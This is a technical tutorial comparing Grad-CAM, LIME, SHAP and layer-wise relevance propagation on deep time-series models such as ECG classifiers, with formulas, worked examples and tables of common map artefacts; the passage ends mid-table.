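# Comparing Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation on deep time-series models

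## The four methods and what they are asked to explain

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP explain a single output of a trained machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The methods appeared between 2015 and 2017, with demonstrations mostly on photographs, text and tables. Researchers in medicine and engineering now also use them on time series such as heart recordings, machine sensor readings and electricity demand. The software can be adapted with little effort, but it is much less clear that the results mean the same thing on a time series as on a photograph.

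### Time series and the networks that process them

*Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022) defines a time series as an ordered set of observations, each holding one or more numbers. The series can be pictured as a grid of channels by time steps, where a channel is one of the signals that run in parallel and a time step is one moment. A hospital electrocardiogram (ECG) usually has 12 channels, called leads, so ten seconds at 100 measurements per second per lead fill a 12 by 1,000 grid, or 12,000 numbers. Each number is the signal's amplitude at that point, after any normalisation.

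A classifier maps such a grid to one score for each class, such as "normal rhythm" or "atrial fibrillation". The network first computes a raw number for each class, called the logit, and softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The methods explain the class score, which can be either the logit or the probability. A forecaster maps the same kind of grid to the values of future time steps.

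Most deep models for these tasks belong to a few families. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes them and gives their formulas. A one-dimensional convolutional network slides short filters along the time axis. Each filter is a small set of learned weights, and its output, a feature map, is large wherever the signal matches the filter's pattern. Deeper layers filter the feature maps of earlier ones, so a unit in a deeper layer depends on a longer stretch of the signal. Classification networks commonly average each of the last feature maps over time and compute the class scores from those averages. Grad-CAM depends on the time axis, which the network keeps until this averaging step.

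Recurrent networks process the series one step at a time, updating a hidden state (a vector of numbers) from the new measurement and the previous state. Plain recurrent networks learn long-range dependencies badly. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) therefore adds gates, learned multipliers that control how much of the old state to keep and how much to overwrite. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly with fewer weights.

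A transformer uses attention, which computes for every position in the series a weighted average over all the others, with weights that depend on the content of the series. It has no sliding filters or running state. Attention ignores order, so designers add a code for each position to the input. In the original design, the amount of computation grows with the square of the series length, which is a problem for long recordings.

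### Four ways to lay a map over a signal

Suppose a network trained on labelled ECGs gives one patient's recording a probability of 0.88 for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and a cardiologist wants to know what in the trace led to that probability. Post-hoc methods compute an explanation after training, without changing the network. The explanation is an attribution map, which gives each time step, and each channel where the method allows it, a score for how much that value contributed to the chosen output. This score is the value's relevance, which is positive if the value raised the class score and negative if it lowered it. Software then overlays the scores on the trace as colours.

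LRP is the oldest of the four. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) start with the class score and distribute it backward through the network, layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it. The total stays the same at every layer, so the relevances of all 12,000 ECG values add up to the class score. Bach and colleagues defined the method as a set of constraints that several different algorithms satisfy, so two people who both used LRP may have different maps.

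LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built it for any classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?*. On an ECG, the user first cuts the recording into segments, runs of neighbouring time steps that the method hides or keeps as one unit. LIME then makes many copies with random segments hidden, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the results, with more weight on copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the segments' scores. LIME fills each hidden segment with a replacement value, also called the baseline, reference or background, which might be zero or the channel's average.

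Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It weights each map by how strongly the class score responds to small changes in it, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016; conference version 2017). The result is coarse, with a grid of only 14 by 14 cells for a whole photograph on the image networks in the paper. An ECG network whose last layer has 125 positions would give one score for every eight time steps, which the software stretches to fit the trace. All 12 leads share these scores because, in the usual design, the first layer of filters has already mixed them.

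SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which splits a payoff among players by averaging what each one adds over all the orders in which they could join. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of the input as players and the model's output, minus its average output, as the payoff. Exact calculation is impractical for long inputs, so they proposed approximations. Kernel SHAP runs the model on many partly hidden copies of the input, much as LIME does but with a different weighting, and Deep SHAP passes scores backwards through the network. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME and LRP explanations share SHAP's basic form, a starting value plus one term for each part of the input.

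The table gives the practical differences. The entries on sums and most of those on cost come from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these method families.

| Method | Access needed | Unit scored | Signed? | Do the scores sum to the output? | Model runs per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | All layers and weights | Each time step in each channel | Yes, under most rules | Yes, apart from what bias terms and stabilising constants absorb | One forward, one backward |
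| LIME | Inputs and outputs only | Segment | Yes | Only with the Shapley weighting | Many forward, often thousands |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer and its gradients | Position in that layer, all channels together | No, negatives become zero | No | One forward, part of one backward |
| Kernel SHAP | Inputs and outputs only | Usually a segment | Yes | Yes, together with the average output | Many forward, often thousands |
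| Deep SHAP | All layers and weights | Each time step in each channel | Yes | Approximately, depending on the layers | One forward and backward per replacement series |

Segments matter so much for LIME and Kernel SHAP because both methods run the model on many copies of a recording with different segments hidden. Twenty half-second segments allow 2^20 combinations of hidden and kept, just over a million. Cutting each of the 12 leads separately gives 240 segments, and no sample of copies comes close to covering their combinations. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction of a large image network with LIME took about ten minutes. ECG networks are smaller and hardware is faster now, but the difference between two passes and five thousand per recording will still matter to a hospital that wants maps for 10,000 recordings.

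All these methods produce a list of separate scores, which may suit signals poorly. In atrial fibrillation, for example, much of the evidence is the uneven spacing between heartbeats, which is not located at any one time step. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a July 2026 paper, argues on theoretical grounds that the one-score-per-value format is structurally inadequate for time series, because such scores leave out how later values depend on earlier ones. The paper proposes a stricter criterion but leaves open how to build a method that meets it, so people who need an attribution map today still have to choose among existing methods.

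### Why a convincing map proves little

An attribution map can be judged on faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model relied on, and on plausibility, which is how well it matches what a human expert expects to see. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will act on it.

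A plausible map can still be wrong about the network. If a cardiologist marks the part of an ECG trace that shows the disease and the map highlights exactly that part, the map gets a high plausibility score. But if the network in fact used a recording artefact at the edge of the trace, the map is wrong, and its agreement with the cardiologist hides the error. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about benchmarks that score maps by their overlap with human annotations.

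An explanation that looks wrong can also be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Any reader can easily spot that problem in text. The equivalent in a signal might be a faint hum from one hospital's power supply, which hardly anyone would recognise from a coloured trace.

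The maps these methods produce are hard to judge by eye when the input is a time series. Theissler and colleagues point out that if a map of a rooster image highlights the comb, anyone can check that it makes sense, whereas a time series often means nothing without domain knowledge. Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, likewise note that people understand a photo or a sentence at once but are not used to seeing the world as a curve. They expect visual inspection to be less useful for time series than for images or text.

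Even trained readers can find attribution maps of signals hard to interpret. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) uses integrated gradients, a method related to those above, to explain a model that estimates heart rate from an optical pulse sensor. The maps highlighted individual time points, and the paper describes them as hard to interpret and of limited use. This is partly because heartbeat, breathing and wrist motion all add into each value of the signal, whereas each pixel in a photograph belongs to one object because objects block those behind them. Even an expert therefore has no firm idea which points in the signal should be bright.

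Some methods multiply by the input's amplitude, so their ECG maps can be bright on the tallest spike in each heartbeat simply because it is tall. Doctors also look at that spike first, so the brightness can be mistaken for a sign that the model has learned what they look for.

So faithfulness needs tests that do not rely on visual judgment. Researchers replace the highest-scoring values and measure how the output changes (a deletion test), randomise the model's weights and check whether the map changes (a randomisation check), or build artificial data in which the informative time steps are known (a known-answer dataset). No single test is conclusive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, describes all such measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and it still treats validating faithfulness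 as an open problem.

### Which number the map explains

An attribution method explains a single number, and the user has to choose that number before computing a map. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) calls it the explanation target. For a classifier, the target is usually the score of the highest-scoring class, but another class can be more interesting. If the network missed a case of atrial fibrillation, the map for "atrial fibrillation" is probably more useful than the map for "normal". LIME, for example, explains each class separately.

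The four methods also differ in whether they explain the logit or the probability by default. Selvaraju and colleagues compute Grad-CAM from the score before softmax. LRP users commonly do the same. For example, *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (2019) removes the softmax layer before applying LRP to recordings of people walking. Ribeiro and colleagues use LIME to explain the probability, while SHAP explains whatever function the user passes in. Someone who runs all four with standard settings can easily end up comparing maps of two different quantities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that attribution work generally does not distinguish clearly between the logit and the probability.

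Suppose the ECG network has two classes, with a logit of 3 for atrial fibrillation and 1 for normal. Softmax depends only on the difference of 2, which gives the earlier probability of 0.88. Suppose also that a burst of muscle noise in the recording added 2 to both logits. Without the burst they would be 1 and −1, and the probability would still be 0.88. A map of the logit can therefore attribute two of the three points to the noise, while a map of the probability should attribute nothing to it.

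*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) turns this into an attack by altering an image classifier to add the same amount to every logit. This leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the Grad-CAM map computed from the logits. The original and altered networks have the same training loss, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. The network was altered deliberately, so the example doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces the problem. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues on similar grounds for using the probability, because the loss function works on the softmax output and the logit is an intermediate step.

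The probability also has a weakness, because it barely changes when an important segment is hidden from a very confident prediction. With logits of 8 and 0, for example, the probability is 0.9997. Hiding a segment that contributes three points to the first logit lowers the probability only to 0.9933.

For two classes, the simplest solution is to explain the difference between the logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The noise burst then cancels, and the important segment keeps its three points. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) shows the effect on a photograph of a train. When the target is the raw score for "passenger car", both the car and the locomotive appear as positive evidence. When the target is built from the ratio of probabilities, the locomotive correctly turns negative, because it is evidence for a competing class. ECG models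 that allow several diagnoses at once are different. They usually give each diagnosis its own independent probability, so raising every logit equally would change all of the probabilities.

A model that forecasts electricity demand for the next 24 hours has 24 outputs, and each has its own map. The forecast for the first hour may depend mostly on the latest readings, and the forecast for the last hour on the same hour yesterday. Users can explain one step or the sum of all the steps, though positive and negative contributions may cancel in the sum. In *Time series saliency maps*, the map for a forecasting model highlighted mostly the last input points. Such a map is hard to interpret without knowing which future step it explains.

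Bach and colleagues designed LRP for classifiers in which an output of zero means maximal uncertainty, so it makes sense to divide the whole score among the inputs. Zero has no such meaning for a forecast. If a model predicts 520 megawatts and its average prediction is 500, SHAP divides the 20-megawatt difference, while LRP, applied directly to that output, divides all 520.

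## Computing Grad-CAM on a sequence model

Grad-CAM scores the positions of a hidden layer and then maps those scores back to the input signal. The example is again a 12-lead ECG of 1,000 time steps and a network whose last convolutional layer has 125 positions.

### The steps and the formula

1. Run the recording through the network and keep the feature maps Aₖ(i) of the chosen layer. Here k numbers the maps and i numbers the N positions, so N is 125.
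2. Pick the class score y and backpropagate from it to that layer. This gives the gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i), the rate at which y changes when that one value changes slightly.
3. Average each map's gradients over time. The average is the map's weight: αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i).
4. At each position, add up the maps using these weights and replace a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU: L(i) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i)).
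5. Stretch the N scores to the length of the input, usually by linear interpolation, and colour the trace with them.

These formulas are from Selvaraju and colleagues, with a single time index replacing the height and width indices used for images. *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection* (2025) follows the same steps to find which parts of a ground-vibration recording lead a network to detect a small earthquake.

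Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (2016) applied to time series. CAM works only on networks that average each feature map over time and feed the averages straight into a linear layer. Such a network computes its logit as y = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σᵢ Aₖ(i), where the wₖ are learned weights and b is a constant. Swapping the two sums gives y = b + (1/N) Σᵢ M(i), where M(i) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i) is the class activation map. Position i therefore contributes M(i)/N to the logit.

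The gradient of that logit with respect to Aₖ(i) is wₖ/N at every position. So αₖ is also wₖ/N, and Grad-CAM before the ReLU is CAM divided by N, a constant factor that is removed when the software rescales the map for display. On these networks, the scores before the ReLU also add up to y − b, so they divide the logit, apart from the bias b, exactly among the positions. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a review, shows nearly identical CAM and Grad-CAM maps of body-skeleton recordings, as expected.

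Ozyegen, Prayogo and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Interpretable Time Series Clustering Using Local Explanations* that Grad-CAM may suit time series better than CAM, because the averaging layer that CAM requires can obscure a short spike. That is a reason to build a network without the layer. If the network already has one, the two methods give the same map, so switching to Grad-CAM does not recover the spike.

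The averaging in step 3 loses information when later layers treat positions differently. Suppose one feature map responds to spikes, and the next layer counts a spike in the first half of the recording for the class and a spike in the second half against it, equally strongly. The averaged gradient is zero, so spikes contribute nothing to the Grad-CAM map. *Learnable Dynamic Temporal Pooling for Time Series Classification* (2021) has this problem because its networks learn separate class weights for separate stretches of the series. It therefore multiplies each value by its own gradient, M(i) = Σₖ Aₖ(i) · ∂y/∂Aₖ(i), and skips the averaging.

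### Which layer, which score, and the missing negatives

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because it has the most class-specific features of the layers that still keep positions. They found that maps from progressively shallower layers were worse at locating objects. In a 200-layer image network, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers and more where the network reduced its resolution. For a signal, it therefore makes sense to compare one layer per resolution. An earlier layer gives finer timing, but its features may be as generic as "steep rise", which occurs in every heartbeat of every class.

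Networks that produce an output for every time step or pixel usually have a second half, the decoder, that restores the resolution. Their last convolutional layer can be at or near full resolution, and *Interpretable temporal fusion network of multi- and multi-class arrhythmia classification* (2025) takes its Grad-CAM maps from that layer. Maps from such layers look much tidier, which can mislead. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026) computes Grad-CAM at three depths of a network that outlines the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound video. The maps are diffuse at the end of the encoder and fit the ventricle closely at a late decoder layer. But a layer that close to the output already holds something like the finished outline, so a good fit there is weak evidence of which parts of the video the network used.

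Grad-CAM can be computed for either a logit or a probability. With two classes and softmax, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. The map of the probability therefore has the same shape as the map of the logit difference, but is fainter. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.1 at p = 0.88 and about 0.0003 at p = 0.9997, which matters only when comparing brightness across recordings without rescaling. The map of a single logit can have a different shape because it leaves out the competing class. In ECG models that give each diagnosis an independent probability, p(1 − p) multiplies the gradient of that diagnosis's logit alone, so the logit and probability maps have the same shape.

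The ReLU in step 4 removes evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues justified it with an image test: without the ReLU, the error in locating the labelled object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. The negative regions mostly belonged to other objects in the picture. That test measures how well a map finds objects, but doctors reading a signal often want the negative evidence too. For example, a small, regular wave before each heartbeat is good evidence against atrial fibrillation, and a Grad-CAM map for atrial fibrillation leaves it blank. Selvaraju and colleagues also compute a map with the sign of the gradients reversed, which shows the part that the ReLU removed. Some papers, such as *Interpretable AI for Time-Series* (2025), leave the ReLU out of the formula without comment, so a blank region may mean "irrelevant" in one Grad-CAM map and "not positive" in another.

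### How much signal one score covers

The 125 scores lie eight time steps apart, but each one depends on a much longer stretch of signal, called its receptive field. *Interpretable AI for Time-Series* gives the standard calculation. Start with one time step, and for each layer add (filter length − 1) times the product of the strides of all earlier layers, where the stride is the number of positions a filter moves at a time. Four layers that would turn 1,000 time steps into 125 positions give:

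| Layer | Filter length | Stride | Positions | Time steps covered by one position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 500 | 1 + 6 × 1 = 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 250 | 7 + 4 × 2 = 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 125 | 15 + 4 × 4 = 31 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 125 | 31 + 2 × 8 = 47 |

One score thus covers 47 time steps, or nearly half a second at 100 measurements per second. That is more than half a heartbeat at a normal pulse, and several times the width of the beat's main spike. Neighbouring scores share 39 of their 47 steps. This is a small network; the convolutional part of the model in *Interpretable AI for Time-Series* covers about 200 time steps per position.

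The calculated receptive field gives the outer limit of the time steps that affect a position in the feature map, and steps near its middle usually count for more. This limit can be too low for networks with squeeze-and-excitation modules, which multiply each feature map by a factor computed from the whole recording, so that every position depends a little on all of it. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* describes a study in which such modules made Grad-CAM maps of motion-sensor data clearer, but a clearer map does not prove that each position depends on fewer time steps.

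### What stretching does to the map

Linear interpolation draws straight lines between the 125 points, and the smooth slopes make the scores look more precise than they are. If only one position is active, the plot shows a triangle 16 time steps wide, whether the network responded to a five-step notch or a 40-step wave.

Stretching can also shift the map in time. Designers usually pad a signal with extra values at both ends so that the filters do not shorten it. Without padding, the four layers above would output 120 positions, the first centred on time step 23 and the last on time step 975, counting from zero. Software that spreads the 120 scores evenly over the recording puts the first at step 0 and the last at step 999. Near the start, the colour then appears almost a quarter of a second too early, enough to move it from a heartbeat's main spike to the small wave before it. The error shrinks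 to zero in the middle and reverses towards the end. Placing each score at the centre of its receptive field avoids this error.

Causal filters, which are common in live monitoring and forecasting, cover only the current and earlier time steps. Each position covers the 47 steps up to and including its own, so the colour instead appears at the end of a pattern.

Fauvel, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *XCM*, compare two networks on artificial series of 100 time steps with a square pulse at steps 60 to 80. The earlier network, MTEX-CNN, uses partial padding and strides above one. Its time map had high scores only from step 68, and its map per channel had high scores from step 34 to step 83. XCM, the network they propose, uses full padding and a stride of one, so its maps need no stretching along the time axis. XCM's high scores ran from step 63 to step 76. The networks also arrange their layers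 differently, but a variant of XCM with its layers in sequence, as in MTEX-CNN, gave the same maps as XCM. This supports the explanation by padding, though the comparison rests on one plotted series and one threshold for "high".

### Why the map says when but not which channel

In an ordinary one-dimensional network, each filter of the first layer spans all the channels. At every time step it multiplies the 12 leads by its weights and adds the products into one number, from which the contribution of each lead cannot be recovered. All later layers work from these sums, so the 12 leads share one score per position. *dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) shows this for a smash and a clear in badminton, recorded as six channels of motion data. CAM marks one time window across all six channels, so a coach cannot tell from it what distinguishes the strokes.

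One workaround is to add a second method. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses Grad-CAM for timing in brain recordings and compares electrodes by multiplying each input value by its gradient. The electrode map depends directly on input amplitude, so it does not measure the same thing as the Grad-CAM map.

Another option is to keep the channels apart inside the network. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), a study of a heart condition caused by an extra electrical pathway, treats the 12-lead recording as an image with leads along one side. Its network uses two-dimensional filters with a stride of one, so the feature maps stay the same size as the recording and Grad-CAM gives a score for every lead at every time step. Boniol and colleagues tested a stricter version,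 in which each filter covers only one channel at a time. That network did no better than guessing when two classes differed only in whether patterns in two channels occurred at the same moment.

XCM is designed to get both by running two branches in parallel, one with filters that cover a single channel and the other with filters that span all channels. The network joins their outputs and passes them through one more convolutional layer. Fauvel and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to the first layer of each branch, which gives one map over channels and time and another over time alone.

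These maps can be imprecise despite their full resolution. Fauvel and colleagues tuned the filter length for accuracy, and on 15 of their 30 benchmark datasets the best length was 80% or 100% of the whole series. With filters that long, the score at each time step depends on most of the recording. The square-pulse test used a filter length of only 20%, but the map over channels was still periodically bright on the second channel, which was the same sine wave in both classes. Fauvel and colleagues dismiss this pattern as uninformative because it is uniform, but a user with real data would not know which channel to dismiss.

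dCAM keeps filters that span all channels and works out each channel's role by moving it around. The network receives a stack of copies of the recording, each with the channels in a different order, and learns to classify from the stack. CAM then gives one row of scores per copy. To explain a recording, the method repeats this for many random channel orders, 100 in the paper's experiments, because 12 channels alone have about 479 million possible orders. It then averages the scores into M̄(d, p, t), the activation at time t when channel d sits in place p.

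If moving channel d to different positions does not change the activation at time t, the channel probably does not matter at that time. So the score of channel d at time t is the variance of M̄(d, p, t) over the positions p, multiplied by the average activation at time t over all channels and positions. Because variance has no sign, a high score means that the channel mattered but does not show whether it raised or lowered the class score.

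Boniol and colleagues applied dCAM to robot-assisted surgery, using data from 76 sensor channels and a network that recognises novices. Earlier work with CAM had identified pulling the suture with the left hand as typical of novices. dCAM found the same gesture and also highlighted the sensor for the angle of the left gripper. If the network misclassifies many of the reordered copies, that is a warning that the map is probably poor. dCAM works poorly when there are many channels and the evidence depends on several of them. With 100 channels, the networks were close to guessing on the artificial data where timing across channels defined the classes.

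XCM and dCAM both require training a new network. dCAM also needs an averaging layer before the classifier, which is why Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, could not use it with ROCKET, a classifier based on random filters. A hospital that already runs an ordinary one-dimensional network cannot use either method to find out which lead that network relied on.

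### Transformers and recurrent networks

A transformer has no final convolutional layer, but its last block produces a table with one row per token (a short piece of the signal) and one column per feature. The Grad-CAM formula works unchanged if each column is treated as a feature map. Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues do this in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026) for a transformer trained on more than a million ECGs. They arrange the tokens from the last self-attention block as a time series and compute Grad-CAM on it. For their convolutional network, they use the last convolutional layer as usual.

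Grad-CAM maps are harder to interpret on a transformer than on a convolutional network. By the last block, attention has mixed information from the whole recording into every token, so each token's receptive field is the full ten seconds and the token need not describe its own stretch of signal. In the examples that Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues reviewed, their transformer's maps were focused, while the maps of two other ECG models were diffuse or noisy. Some transformers classify from one special token, so the other tokens have no effect on the score after the last block. Their gradients are then zero, and the map is blank unless the user takes the tokens from before that block.

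Grad-CAM is poorly suited to recurrent networks. Their hidden states can serve as feature maps, but each state summarises the whole sequence so far, so a highlighted time step may reflect evidence that arrived at that step or evidence carried over from much earlier. Some networks run an LSTM alongside a convolutional branch, and applying Grad-CAM to the convolutional branch does not show what the LSTM contributed. Fauvel and colleagues explain such a network with SHAP instead.

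When convolutional layers feed a recurrent part, the gradient can flow back through the recurrent part, and Grad-CAM shows which convolutional features mattered. *Adapting Visualization Techniques for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2024) does this for a network that detects fights and shootings in video. In one shooting scene, the firearm was barely visible on the map. In a fight scene, the map seemed to focus correctly on the two people, but a more detailed contour drawing of the activation revealed a flaw in the model.

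### Typical failures on the plot

An almost uniform map is one of the hardest to judge. *Automatic classification of plasma regions in near-Earth space with supervised machine learning* (2020) shows a CAM for the solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun, with values above 0.8 from second 20 to second 160. The paper concludes that almost the whole signal contributes, which is plausible for such a steady class. However, if each position in a network's feature map covers most of the window, a single event could produce the same map.

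Grad-CAM computes its map for one class, by default the predicted one, so the map of a misclassified recording shows the evidence for the wrong class unless the user picks another. *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (2024) points this out for recordings of body movement.

| What the plot shows | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A smooth hump much wider than any wave in the signal | Long receptive field, plus interpolation | Calculate the receptive field and plot the unstretched scores |
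| Colour beside a feature, further off near both ends | Layers without padding | Place each score at the centre of its receptive field |
| Colour at the end of every pattern | Causal filters | Draw the stretch before each score that it covers |
| The same colours on every channel | First-layer filters that span all channels | Read the map as timing only |
| Nearly even colour throughout | Evidence spread over the recording, or positions that each depend on most of it | Compare with an earlier layer |
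| No colour at all | Negative totals everywhere, or gradients of zero at the chosen layer | Inspect the gradients and the values before ReLU |
| Strong colour for a class with a probability near zero | Software that rescales each map to its own maximum | Use one colour scale for all maps |
| A bright strip at the very start or end | Padding, or a real artefact in the recording | Shift the window and see whether the strip moves with the signal |

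## Computing layer-wise relevance propagation on a sequence model

LRP scores the input values directly, so it can give each of the 12 ECG leads its own relevance at each time step, even when the network's first filters span all the leads. However, the user has to choose a rule for every type of layer, and different rules can produce very different relevance maps for the same prediction.

### Dividing the score layer by layer

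LRP starts with the class score, for example a logit of 3 for atrial fibrillation, and passes it backward through the layers to the input signal. Each unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the units it feeds.

Conservation means that total relevance stays the same at every layer. When it holds, a user can read a relevance of 0.3 as a tenth of a logit of 3. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares conservation to Kirchhoff's law, by which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

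Conservation alone doesn't make a relevance map meaningful. Bach and colleagues show this by dividing a linear classifier's score among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The shares sum to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, so an input that lowered a positive score appears to have raised it.

The basic rule, or LRP-0, therefore uses signed contributions. When the network processes a recording, unit i with activation aᵢ adds aᵢwᵢⱼ to the input of unit j, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. The total input of unit j is zⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ, where bⱼ is the unit's bias, a learned constant. Each contributor gets the same fraction of the relevance as it supplied of the total:

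Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

For example, suppose a unit has a relevance of 2, a bias of 1 and three inputs, A, B and C, with activations of 2, 3 and 0 and weights of 2, −1 and 1. The contributions are 4, −3 and 0, and with the bias they add up to 2. Under the basic rule, A receives 4, B −3, C 0 and the bias 1. A receives more than the unit's total relevance because B's contribution is negative.

### What the biases absorb

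The bias has no units below it, so its share of the relevance goes no further down the network. In the example, the three inputs together receive only 1 of the 2 points. Bach and colleagues give the general formula, in which the bias takes the fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of the unit's relevance. A negative bias has the opposite effect. If the inputs contributed 3 and the bias −1, the inputs would receive 3 points from a unit with a relevance of 2.

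These gains and losses build up over the layers, so it helps to compare the sum of all 12,000 relevances in an ECG map with the logit. If the sum is 1.1 and the logit is 3, the biases account for most of the score, and the colours on the trace don't show their share.

Some versions of LRP distribute the bias's share of the relevance among the inputs instead. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) controls this with a factor set to 1 to conserve the total or 0 to leave that share with the biases. *XNAP* (2020), which explains next-step predictions in business processes, uses the same factor. The drawback of conserving the total is that inputs that contributed nothing also receive some of the extra relevance. In the example, C would receive a third of a point although its activation is zero. If a hospital pads short recordings with zeros, the padding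 could receive relevance in the same way.

### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

A ReLU unit outputs zⱼ when zⱼ is positive and zero otherwise. If all the activation functions in a network are ReLUs, the basic rule gives each input value a relevance equal to that value multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to it.

The proof works backward from the output. Assume that in some layer every unit's relevance is its activation times its gradient, Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score and the gradient is 1. An active unit has aⱼ = zⱼ, so Rⱼ/zⱼ = gⱼ, and an inactive unit has zero relevance. The basic rule then gives the layer below Rᵢ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ, summed over the active units. By the chain rule, that sum is the gradient with respect to aᵢ, so the assumption also holds one layer down. Repeating this step down to the input signal gives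 Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ, where xᵢ is the amplitude and y is the class score.

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) credits this result to earlier work by Kindermans and colleagues. Sarpong and Commey list it for networks without biases. It also holds with biases if the biases keep their share of the relevance, but then the input relevances don't add up to the whole score.

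LRP-0 and gradient times input produce the same map on an ordinary convolutional network for ECGs, so their agreement is not evidence for either. Because relevance is the gradient times the input, an input value of exactly zero always gets zero relevance, even if the network depends heavily on that part of the trace being flat.

The identity fails for other activation functions because LRP normally passes relevance through them unchanged, whereas the gradient is multiplied by the function's slope. For example, tanh, which maps numbers to the range −1 to 1, has an output of 0.995 and a slope of about 0.01 at an input of 3. A small change to that input barely changes the output, so gradient times input assigns this unit almost no relevance, while LRP keeps its full relevance.

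### Rules that reduce noise

In deep networks, the gradient can jump erratically between nearly identical inputs, a problem known as shattered gradients. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues explain that this makes LRP-0 noisy, and they recommend it only for simple functions, such as the top layers of a network. On an ECG, the noise can appear as neighbouring time steps with almost the same amplitude but relevance of opposite sign.

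The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Adding ε keeps the quotient from blowing up when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. The blow-up cannot happen in a pure ReLU network under the basic rule, because Rⱼ shrinks together with zⱼ, but it can happen with a sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. The constant also absorbs relevance. With ε = 0.5, a unit with zⱼ = 0.1 passes on only 17% of its relevance, while a unit with zⱼ = 20 passes on 98%. As ε grows, the map therefore becomes sparser and its total relevance shrinks.

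The gamma rule favours positive weights by replacing each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and zero otherwise. Negative relevance is still possible, but it weakens as γ increases.

The alpha-beta rule divides the positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Here zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions to unit j, including a positive bias, and zⱼ⁻ is the sum of the negative ones. A common setting is α = 1 and β = 0, which drops negative contributions. The gamma rule approaches the same result as γ becomes very large.

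Bach and colleagues wrote the αβ-rule with a plus sign before β and the condition α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign to the β in later papers. Entering the common setting α = 2, β = 1 into the 2015 formula triples the total relevance at each layer and turns evidence against the class into evidence for it.

The rules divide the same unit's relevance of 2 as follows:

| Rule | A (contributes 4) | B (contributes −3) | C (contributes 0) | Bias (contributes 1) | Absorbed by ε |
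|---|---|---|---|---|---|
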